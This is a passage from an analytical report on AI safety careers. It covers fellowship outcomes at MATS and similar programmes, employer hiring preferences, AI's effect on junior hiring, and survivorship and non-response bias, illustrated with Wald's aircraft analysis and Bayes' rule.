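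| MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | 80% |
| MATS alumni who graduated before 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 75% |
| Fellows from nine programmes | 647 LinkedIn profiles | Clay's judgement, without a formal definition | About 80% |

In the extension follow-up, the figure for the same 18 people is either 61% or 83%, depending on the definition. A five-point gap between two MATS advertisements is small by comparison.

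### Frontier labs

Joining a frontier lab was a common goal in 2024, but the extension fellows had little success. MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and had done so within five months. One fellow got a technical job at a lab, but not in safety, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. In a survey at the end of the extension, most of the 16 respondents said they had worried about their technical readiness. Their concerns included job advertisements that asked for three to five years of engineering experience.

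Outcomes have probably improved since then, but it is hard to tell by how much. In its 2025 call, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at a list of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as non-profits and the UK's AI Security Institute. The total doesn't show how many of them worked at the labs.

Some fellows reach a lab only after several years. On its home page, MATS describes Johannes Treutlein, who took part in summer 2022, started a doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A survey in 2023 would have recorded him as a doctoral student. Nina Panickssery took a shorter route, joining Anthropic as a research scientist after the summer 2023 cohort. MATS chose these examples, so they don't show how common either route is.

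A job at a frontier lab may also involve making AI more capable rather than safer. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) said they worked on AI capabilities. MATS later published descriptions of three such alumni's work, because two more had answered after it compiled the statistics. One worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and another worked there on both alignment and pretraining. The third was at an incubator, working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which few people would call capabilities work. Fellows who joined a lab's safety team had generally classed their work as alignment or control.

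Clay estimated that 4.5% of fellows across all nine programmes, around 30 people, had joined non-safety teams at frontier labs. He was replying to a reader who asked how many alumni were working on capabilities. The figure doesn't quite answer that question, because it may include people in policy, security or sales, and it leaves out people on safety teams whose work also makes models more useful. As a rough estimate, it still suggests that only a small minority of fellows go directly into the capabilities work that critics of the labs worry about.

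### Second fellowships and extensions

About a fifth of fellows do more than one fellowship. In Clay's data, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one besides the fellowship for which he included them. Eighty (12.4%) had done another before it and 72 (11.1%) afterwards, so about 13 must have done both.

His sample covers several kinds of programme. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) run research fellowships in governance, and PIBBS looks for experienced researchers, often with doctorates. Talos, which works on European AI policy, and Tarbell, which trains journalists, focus on placing people in jobs.

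| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% | 25.4% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% | 21.2% |
| PIBBS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% | 25.8% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% | 4.8% |
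| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while for MATS fellows it was the other way round. Clay concludes that ERA is an earlier step towards other programmes. This surprised him, because he considers ERA about as prestigious and competitive as most of the others.

MATS's extensions may also explain part of the contrast. A MATS fellow who needs more time can often stay on instead of applying elsewhere, and Clay apparently doesn't count an extension as another fellowship. According to MATS, 75 of the 98 fellows in the last cohort before the 2025 call were continuing into a six-month extension.

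Extensions have become longer and easier to get since 2024. MATS now offers extensions of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of fellows who apply for one get it. Pivotal offers up to 6 months and accepted about 90% of the applicants from its last cohort. In August 2026, MATS launched a residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. Someone who did a 12-week fellowship, a 12-month extension and a 24-month residency would spend more than three years in MATS programmes, about as long as a short doctorate.

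Some sequences of programmes are more common than others. Clay counted 13 links between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and the ARENA coding course. Naci Cankaya, who has a master's degree in physics, worked on AI hardware at SPAR and then at MATS, and is now at MIRI. Among governance programmes, GovAI had 13 links with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. Catherine Brewer, who moved from the fellowship now called ERA to GovAI, followed one of the most common governance routes.

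Clay found the governance links surprisingly strong, since GovAI has about half as many profiles in his data as MATS. He lists nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS fellows in his data had done any other fellowship, so his counts aren't quite consistent. Some links may come from people he listed under GovAI but not under IAPS. The ranking of the links is probably more reliable than the counts.

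Both the before and after figures are probably too low. Fellows often leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn, which hides some earlier steps, and the profiles include people still in their fellowship, who haven't had a chance to do another one.

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to another programme, since he saw most of the nine programmes as similar in level. One reader thought taking a second fellowship was reasonable, because fellowships provide money and mentorship during a career change, and some people need six months for that change rather than three.

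The answer probably depends on why people apply again. A fellow who moves from a broad programme to a specialised mentor may learn a lot from the second fellowship. But a few fellows in the 2024 extension were considering returning to MATS as their "best, realistic option", which sounds more like the result of a job shortage. Clay's data show the order of people's fellowships but not their reasons for applying.

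### Publications

Most MATS fellows eventually publish something, although some surveys count blog posts as publications. In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the fellowship. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written.

About 75% of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension published their results as a paper, a forum post or code. The MATS report also gives a figure of 57% for conference or peer-reviewed papers, but describes it in one place as a share of the fellows who published and in another as a share of the whole cohort. About 43% of the cohort had such a paper if the first description is correct, and about 57% if the second is.

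Later MATS records track each fellow's papers. The table separates fellows who did only the main programme from those who continued into the extension.

| Cohort | Main programme only, with at least one publication | Continued into the extension, with at least one publication |
|---|---|---|
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| 6, summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
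| 7, winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| 8, summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |
| 9, winter 2025–26 | 12 of 87 (14%) | No separate figure |

The low figures in the last row mostly reflect how recently those fellows started. MATS estimates that cohort 9 had had about six months to publish and cohort 6 about two years. Citations take even longer to accumulate than publications, and averaged 2.2 for cohort 9 and more than 40 for cohort 5.

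An earlier survey gives some evidence that recent fellows catch up. When MATS surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, only 33% of the 18 respondents from the cohort 8 extension reported a publication. In the later records, 63% of that group had published. Among people who did only the main programme in cohort 6, the figure was 64% in the survey and 62% in the records, so that group seems to have had most of its first publications by 2025. The survey and the records cover different people, and some of the groups are very small, so this is suggestive at best. A better comparison would count the papers that each cohort had published a year after it finished.

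In all four cohorts with separate figures, people who took the extension published more often than those who left after the main programme. Those who stayed had more time for research, but MATS had also selected them partly for promising projects, so the extension may explain only some of the difference.

### What alumni say they gained

Alumni of the early programmes valued each other at least as much as their mentors. In MATS's 2024 survey, 82% said their peers were the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. The mentors who helped least generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. Through the programme, 63% of respondents met a research collaborator and 54% met a mentor or adviser, while 15% made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about.

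MATS also asked how the fellowship had helped alumni who got further in applying for jobs. The most common answer was better research or technical skills (49%), followed by achievements that an employer could easily recognise (38%). Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing.

The order was the same in the 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents. MATS analysed the 106 from its fourth cohort or later.

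| What alumni said had helped them | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Something else | 6 |

Alumni in this survey named skills more often than any other single answer, but only two more times than a stronger résumé. The survey's written summary, however, says they named skills less often than connections and credentials. That would make more sense if the summary grouped the answers, because connections and mentors' references together have 45 mentions, though some people may have chosen both.

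The survey also asked where alumni worked, but those results are unusable. In the table, at least two-thirds of respondents in most cohorts worked at a frontier lab and at least 90% worked at an AI safety organisation, while the figure in the text for safety organisations is 50–80% or more. Someone on a lab's safety team might be counted in both categories, but it seems unlikely that so many people were.

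A few alumni described drawbacks. One doctoral student thought that taking time away to do unrelated research had slightly damaged their relationship with their supervisor. A former machine learning engineer said they might have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. A third alumnus said the fellowship had made them feel they didn't belong in the AI safety community, and they had become less involved as a result.

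### New organisations

MATS said in its 2025 call that 10% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. On the rough count of 277 such alumni, that would be about 28 people, but fewer companies, because a company can have several founders. The best-known example is Marius Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. Hobbhahn told MATS that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the programme let them see each other's work before committing to anything.

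Pivotal says that a handful of its 129 alumni have founded organisations, including PRISM Evals. The MATS home page features Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a former fellow with no academic background who worked as a contractor for METR and then co-founded PRISM Eval. These appear to be the same company, with founders from both programmes. Adding up the successes that fellowships report would therefore double-count some organisations, and would do the same for a researcher who went from ERA to MATS.

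## How employers choose researchers

Employers in AI safety say they mainly want people who can do useful work with little supervision. They also say they learn more from a trusted colleague's opinion of an applicant than from a degree or a list of papers. Most of the evidence comes from two rounds of interviews by MATS, a survey by 80,000 Hours and an analysis of job postings. Nobody seems to have compared employers' answers in the interviews and survey with whom they later hired.

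### Three types of researcher

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others, each lasting from 30 minutes to two hours. Its report, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), presents a consensus drawn from these interviews but doesn't count how many interviewees held each view. It covers only technical work, because MATS wasn't confident it had enough data from governance organisations.

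MATS divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually on an existing research agenda, and use each result to choose the next experiment. MATS's examples include Neel Nanda. Connectors link experiments to theory and come up with new agendas, as Alex Turner and Buck Shlegeris have done. Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but are best at managing people and projects or explaining the work to others. Few people fit only one type, and experience tends to blur the differences.

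John Teichman carried out a second round for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, with 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field. This round included some governance employers, though fewer than technical ones. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
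|---|---|---|
| Iterators | High almost everywhere, and the first choice of safety teams at frontier labs | Still the strong preference for technical research, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connectors | Low, except for experienced people with a strong record | Most technical organisations interviewed expected them to become more valuable within two years |
| Amplifiers | The first choice of organisations with 10 to 30 staff, and a low priority at smaller ones | Growing, especially in governance and policy |

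One author wrote in a comment that many interviewees in 2024 wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The labs had long lists of experiments and needed people to run them. Small organisations had usually formed around one founder's idea and had little use for someone with a different idea.

A reader pointed out that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Someone with a good new agenda may start an organisation instead of filling a vacancy, so low demand for Connectors in these interviews doesn't show that the field needs few of them. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about founders.

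The later rise in interest is also hard to interpret. The second round was smaller, covered a different mix of employers and defined Connectors more ambitiously. In 2024 a Connector linked theory with experiments, whereas Teichman's Connectors "create entirely new research paradigms". Employers may be keener on the second kind. MATS hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 predictions had held up, according to a reply to a reader's question. The shift towards Connectors is therefore mostly a forecast that employers made while they were still hiring Iterators.

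The evidence on Amplifiers is more consistent. In 2024 a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the report overstated labs' need for Iterators, because the team considered managers its most important hires and was struggling to find them. A MATS author replied that one manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators, so a lab can need managers urgently without needing many of them. Ryan Kidd later told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding more Amplifiers was the easiest gain to be made in building the field. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, from January 2026, he still counted research management among the main shortages, partly, he thought, because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. He also thought a good research manager needn't be a great researcher and might come from project management or executive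 coaching.

### What employers advertise

Job postings avoid some of the problems of interviews, since an employer has to decide what to ask for. A fellow at Astra analysed 3,654 AI safety and security postings that appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board between March 2023 and March 2026. The board's staff tag each posting with one or a few main skills, and the fellow counted the tags. In the table, the figures for other public institutions are the public total minus the UK institute's postings.

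| Employer | Postings | Share of postings that needed each skill |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | Information security 49%, software engineering 39%, research 37% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 215 | Research 54%, policy 39%, software engineering 33% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | Policy 75%, research 40%, software engineering 12% |
| Universities | 229 | Research 86%, policy 22%, information security 20% |
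| Non-governmental organisations | 440 | Research 47%, policy 30%, outreach 21% |
| All postings, including unclassified employers | 3,654 | Research 43%, policy 24%, software engineering 21% |

More of the AI companies' postings called for information security than for research, so most were not for the research jobs that fellowships prepare people for. This is partly because the job board covers security as well as safety, and companies with valuable models need people to protect them. Unlike the rest of the public sector, the UK institute asks for research more often than policy, which fits its mix of technical and governance staff.

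The postings also support what Kidd says about managers. Of 349 leadership posts, 52% were tagged as needing management skills and only 9% as needing research skills. But the tags record only the main skills for each post, so more of the posts may well have required some knowledge of research.

The analysis combines three years of postings, so it can't show whether demand for junior researchers rose or fell during that time. It also leaves out the many jobs that organisations fill without advertising, and senior jobs are probably especially likely to be missing.

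### Why a trusted colleague's opinion matters

The employers Teichman interviewed said they hire cautiously because senior researchers are scarce. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organisation with plenty of money may still be unable to take on another beginner. It looks for people who can choose sensible questions and finish projects mostly on their own. A bad hire also uses up supervision that could have gone to someone else.

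Independence is hard to judge from an application. A paper with six authors doesn't show who had the idea or who noticed that the first experiment was wrong. Someone who worked with the applicant for months usually knows. This is why Teichman's interviewees valued having worked with the applicant themselves, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, above credentials, interviews and even publications.

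The person giving the reference also has to be a good judge. Interviewees found ordinary academic references nearly useless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A researcher who has mentored many newcomers, and whose standards the employer knows, can say how the applicant compares with the others. Applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation also did better in MATS's own selection.

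Hiring is limited by budget approval as well as by the shortage of supervisors. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people but couldn't get approval for the posts.

A fellowship gives an employer several months to watch someone do research before offering them a job. Adam Kaufman, for example, did his MATS project at Redwood Research and stayed there. Fellows who don't stay still leave with a mentor whose opinion other employers may trust. Teichman concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, but MATS runs one and asked for donations at the end of the same report. Still, the conclusion is plausible, since some alumni in MATS's 2025 survey credited a mentor's reference.

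Employers disagreed about how long they needed to observe a researcher. Some found that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of just four weeks, which would let them see four or five times as many people, though each person would have less research to show. A short trial might still be enough to see whether someone fits a particular team. Employers also suggested that every mentor fill in the same evaluation form, with ratings for speed, communication, independence and research taste, which is the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing and how large a project to make of them.

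People who have never worked with a well-known researcher have to show their ability in some other way. In 2025 Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who ran AI safety organisations. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that respondents strongly emphasised doing work in public, such as writing posts or building useful tools, because employers need to see that an applicant can do the job. They also recommended going to events and getting to know people.

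This advice can be reconciled with Teichman's finding that employers learn less from publications than from working with someone, because public work may get an unknown applicant noticed while a trusted reference settles the final decision. The two studies also covered different jobs. Several of Barnes's respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI, but they excluded technical research posts. Barnes wrote to encourage job hunters and didn't report how many of the 38 respondents held each view.

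### Why labs hire engineers from within

Frontier labs do two kinds of technical safety work. Researchers test new ideas, and other staff build the successful ones into the models that customers use. The second job requires fixing one problem without causing others. For example, a change that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often might also make it worse at coding or following instructions.

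People outside a lab can't practise working on its production systems, because they have no access to them. The work also takes software skills that people usually develop over years in industry. Labs therefore fill many of these posts with engineers they already employ, who know the code and the company's standards. Outsiders have a better chance at the research posts, particularly if they specialise in something the lab needs, such as testing language models. This may help explain why few of the MATS extension fellows in 2024 joined a lab within five months.

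Better training could close some of the gap. Fellows who spend twelve weeks working alone on a small model get little practice at working in other people's code or having colleagues review their changes. Teichman's interviewees suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to work in, so that they would get used to both.

### Stated degree requirements and actual hiring

Anthropic tells applicants that it cares about what they can do, not where they learned it. On its recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, the company reports that about half its technical staff have doctorates, about half had no previous experience in machine learning, and some never went to college. It advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their résumé.

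The early count of Anthropic's technical staff also found that half had doctorates. The share seems to have barely changed since then, though the company has grown a great deal. Anthropic may not require a doctorate, but its technical staff are far more likely to have one than software engineers in general. The training may help people pass the interviews, or the company may attract more applicants with doctorates.

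Anthropic's interviews include live coding, in which candidates can look things up. The company recommends that people with an engineering background apply as engineers, because they will do better in the interviews and have just as much influence on the company's direction. Engineers there do a lot of research and are often the first authors of papers, so the work is not sharply divided between people with doctorates who have ideas and engineers who carry them out.

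Anthropic doesn't currently offer internships, which were once a common way for students to show a lab what they could do. Its fellowship seems to be the closest substitute. Neither this fellowship nor OpenAI's requires credentials, though either company could apply different standards to permanent jobs. The job board's tags record skills, not degrees, so they can't show how often OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the UK institute asks for a doctorate.

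### Governance posts

Governance employers complain more that candidates don't know how governments work than that they lack research ability. According to Teichman, many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People can learn some of this from books, but knowing when a proposal has a chance, or whom to talk to first, mostly comes from working in or near a government.

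The work also calls for different skills, and a strong analyst who lacks them may struggle. Much of the work is explaining technical questions to non-experts in meetings, memos and short reports. Teichman's interviewees thought that successful candidates could build relationships with people who disagreed with them, accept partial wins and put up with slow procedures.

Barnes's respondents thought one to three years of general policy work was plenty for someone to start being useful in AI policy. Legal work, contributing to public consultations and studying legislation could all count. The respondents had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

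Some public institutions hire only nationals of certain countries or people who can get a security clearance. Location can rule people out too, since American policy jobs are mostly in Washington and European Union ones in Brussels. Some government posts also require a degree in law or public policy. Technical research has fewer formal barriers, although visas can still be a problem.

A law degree is probably useful for more jobs than formally require one, but legal work is a small part of the market. Only 44 of the 3,654 postings had the legal tag, and 27 of those also required policy skills. Almost half of the 890 policy postings required research skills. Someone with both research and policy skills would qualify for far more of these jobs than a lawyer with no policy background.

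Teichman's interviewees recommended placements in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks for people without government experience. They considered these far more valuable than a solo policy project, because newcomers on a placement learn how institutions work and meet possible employers. These conclusions come from a few interviews, and there is much less public evidence about hiring in governance than in technical research.

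### What AI is doing to junior jobs

In late 2025, employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of the coding and routine experiments. They expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to matter more. Teichman heard that senior engineers were already getting much more out of AI tools than juniors. An experienced engineer notices when the AI has designed a program badly and corrects it, while a junior often accepts the result, which someone then has to rewrite.

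A year later, Anthropic published figures on its own workforce that suggest the change came quickly there. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. *The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026), which quotes the study, reports that juniors fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9%, and from 21% of technical staff to 14%. Postings for juniors dropped especially sharply after December 2025.

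These are shares of a company that tripled in size. If its technical staff also tripled, every 100 people, 21 of them junior, became 300, 42 of them junior. The number of juniors at Anthropic would have doubled even though their share fell by a third. Similarly, the company hired fewer juniors than before only if its total technical hiring grew less than threefold. A newcomer's chances still probably got worse, because the number of applicants is likely to have grown too.

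AI is unlikely to be the only reason for the change. A fast-growing company needs more managers, and a famous one can attract experienced people who would once have turned it down. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, reports that in an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. That is strong evidence of some effect, though most managers didn't report one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes how outside researchers questioned Anthropic's motives and the study's framing, because the company was preparing to sell shares and makes the product whose effects it was reporting.

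In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers once needed large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now does much of that work.

Outside evaluations make this believable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

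METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. To reach this estimate, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and model performance. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing over the next year.

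The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The assessment didn't measure demand for junior staff. But if AI is mainly speeding up well-specified research tasks, the people most exposed are those whose job is to carry out somebody else's plan, including most inexperienced Iterators.

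The shortage of supervisors could make this worse. By August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six hours for every hour a human worked, and Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Senior researchers who spend time checking agents have less time to teach beginners, and beginners have to offer something the agents don't.

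Anthropic is an extreme case, and its figures cover all technical staff, most of whom don't work on safety. Nobody has published comparable numbers for the non-profits and small companies that employ more than half of technical safety researchers. Changes elsewhere in the economy look smaller but are in the same direction. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of experienced workers in those occupations stayed stable. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that researchers at Harvard and INSEAD found entry-level hiring 15% lower at start-ups built around AI than at other start-ups.

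If employers stop training beginners, they will eventually run out of experienced people to hire. Kidd wants to recruit more mid-career professionals from other fields, who can manage teams and oversee work done by AI. These hires would still need time to learn which safety questions are worth asking. The longer extensions and residencies at MATS may provide some of the training that a first job used to. Senior staff may also lose skills. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, some worried that relying on AI would weaken the technical knowledge they needed to supervise it.

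## Who is missing from the records

Several people who collected evidence on AI safety careers, including Nonlinear's interviewer, warned of survivorship bias. A general warning doesn't help much, because the size of the error depends on who is missing and how they differ from the people included. The error can be bounded in some cases, but in others nobody has the data.

### Aircraft that returned and firms that survived

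The usual example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, wanted to estimate how likely a hit was to bring down a plane, but the only planes anyone could examine were the ones that had come back.

In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, Wald works through an invented mission of 400 planes. Of the 359 that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Wald assumes that only hits bring planes down and that earlier hits don't weaken a plane. If q is the chance of surviving a single hit, then about 68/q planes took exactly one hit, 29/q² took two, and so on. The total must be 160, the 400 planes minus the 240 that weren't hit, so q is about 0.85.

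He then asks which parts of the plane are most vulnerable. He assumes that bullets strike each part in proportion to its area, and compares that with the hits on the planes that returned:

Chance of surviving a hit on a part = (the part's share of hits on returning planes ÷ its share of all hits) × 0.85

| Part | Share of the plane's surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit brings the plane down |
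|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Everything else | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The fuselage has the most holes and is one of the safest places to take a hit. The engines have fewer holes than their size would suggest because many planes with damaged engines never came back.

Wald also showed that the holes in the returning planes aren't enough to identify a plane's vulnerable parts. Suppose a plane has two parts, and all the holes in the returning planes are in one of them. The holes would look the same whether the gunners never hit the other part or every plane they hit there went down. To tell which had happened, Wald needed to know how hits were distributed over all the planes, including the lost ones. He suggested working this out from the spread of the guns or firing dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they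 landed.

Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour, although in the popular story the military wants to armour the fuselage and Wald tells them to armour the engines. But W. Allen Wallis, who wrote a memoir of the group, later recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald had reasoned from the planes that were missing.

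Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, found the same problem in advice about management. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), he argues that people learn from the firms they can see, which are the survivors, and that books and the business press concentrate on the most successful survivors. Risky practices can then look good even if they don't change average performance across all firms.

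Suppose 100 people quit their jobs to do AI safety research on short grants, and another 100 keep their jobs and do research in the evenings. Ten of those who quit write ten good papers each, and the other 90 write nothing. Everyone who kept a job writes one good paper. Each group has produced 100 papers, so quitting made no difference on average. But anyone who looks up the authors will find that those who quit wrote ten papers each and the others wrote one, because the 90 who wrote nothing are missing from the records.

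Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004). The speaker said these entrepreneurs didn't give up after early failures and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these traits were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". Someone without them would have stopped before losing much money.

Published histories of AI safety researchers praise much the same traits. Ryan Kidd kept going after two rejections, and John Wentworth left a career in data science for independent research. Both stories are presumably accurate, but they can't show whether persistence usually leads to success, because someone who persisted for five years without achieving it would be unlikely to appear in the same collection. Denrell also noticed that people call the same decision visionary if it worked and reckless if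 it didn't, and they could easily do this with a decision to leave a doctorate.

### Why a common trait need not be an advantage

Most of the figures on researchers' backgrounds give the share of researchers who have some trait, such as a doctorate. A newcomer usually wants to know something else, namely the chance that a person with the trait becomes a researcher. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(admitted, given a doctorate) = P(doctorate, given admitted) × P(admitted) ÷ P(doctorate)

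The last term is the share of doctorates in the whole applicant pool, and records of successful people leave it out.

Suppose a fellowship has 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have doctorates. It admits 50 people, 10 of them with doctorates. A report on the fellows would correctly state that 20% have a doctorate. But applicants with doctorates were no more likely to be admitted than the others, since 10 of 200 got in with a doctorate and 40 of 800 without one, which is 5% in both cases.

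The same 50 fellows could have come from quite different pools.

| Applicants with a doctorate, out of 1,000 | Share of doctorates among the 50 admitted | Chance of admission with a doctorate | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 4.4% |
| 200 | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| 400 | 20% | 2.5% | 6.7% |

To see whether applicants with doctorates were more likely to become fellows, divide the share of fellows who have doctorates by the share of applicants who do. The share among fellows alone doesn't show this. Wald's formula for aircraft engines uses the same kind of ratio, dividing the engines' share of the hits on surviving planes by their share of all hits.

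The share of Anthropic's applicants who have doctorates isn't public. About half its technical staff have them, and we can assume for illustration that the same is true of the people it hires now. If a fifth of applicants have doctorates, an applicant with one is four times as likely to be hired as an applicant without. If half do, the chances are equal. If 70% do, which is possible for a famous research company, applicants with doctorates are less than half as likely to be hired as the others.

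MATS comes closer to supplying figures for both applicants and fellows. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 28% of fellows had a doctorate or were working on one, and in the next application round 20% of applicants were at doctoral level. If "doctoral level" includes students, and if the two rounds attracted similar people, doctoral applicants were about one and a half times as likely to get in as the rest. Both assumptions are shaky, and the categories on MATS's form seem to have changed at least once.

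Even a perfect comparison of this kind would cover only people who applied. It would miss those who didn't apply because they decided a fellowship wasn't for people like them or because they couldn't get a visa.

### What silence can hide

Surveys of alumni also miss people, because many alumni don't answer. Suppose a fraction r of alumni reply, and a share p of those who reply work in AI safety. The share of all alumni who work in the field is then between r × p, if no non-respondents do, and r × p + (1 − r), if all of them do.

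If a survey has a 25% response rate and 90% of respondents are in the field, the true share among everyone surveyed is between 22.5% and 97.5%. The width of this range always equals the share of people who did not respond, so it is the same for a survey with a thousand replies as for one with fifty if their response rates are equal.

MATS's 2024 alumni survey is one of the few with enough information to calculate how much non-response could change the results. Its 72 respondents were 46% of about 157 alumni, so about 85 did not respond. Since 78% of respondents were working on alignment, the share among all alumni was between 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, and 90%, if all of them were. For jobs or internships in alignment or control, which 49% of respondents had, the range is 23% to 77%.

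The extremes of the range are unlikely. It would be odd if none of the 85 alumni who didn't respond had stayed in the field. If they were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, which seems to me a fairly pessimistic guess, the overall share would be about 57%. MATS's later figure of 80% suggests that the true share was closer to the top of the range.

MATS's 2025 alumni survey had 123 respondents, but the published analysis doesn't give the number of people invited. If MATS wrote to all of the roughly 450 fellows it had trained by then, just over a quarter replied. MATS warns that the survey was voluntary and drew heavily on engaged and successful alumni, and advises treating the results as an upper limit on what the programme achieves. That is sensible, but it holds only if the alumni who didn't reply did worse than those who did. Some may have been too busy with a demanding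 job at a lab to reply, while alumni who were looking for work had a reason to stay in touch.

Other programmes publish even less. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined what 17 of them had published about their results. Only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and without it readers can't calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. BlueDot Impact, for instance, reports that 25% of its graduates move into "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates it counted. LASR Labs, another research programme, gives a figure of 90% for alumni who went on to work in AI safety or security, but publishes it only in recruitment posts.

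### A survey that spread through two forums

The list or channel through which a survey could reach people is called its sampling frame, and anyone outside it never gets the chance to respond. The early 2024 survey by Berg and colleagues shows how much can depend on the sampling frame, and how hard it is to settle disagreements about it afterwards.

Berg and colleagues ran the survey for AE Studio, a company that was fairly new to alignment research. They posted links on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum to two questionnaires, one for technical alignment researchers and one for people in effective altruism who didn't do such work. For each eligible respondent, they gave $40 to an organisation of that person's choice. About 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people from the wider movement replied.

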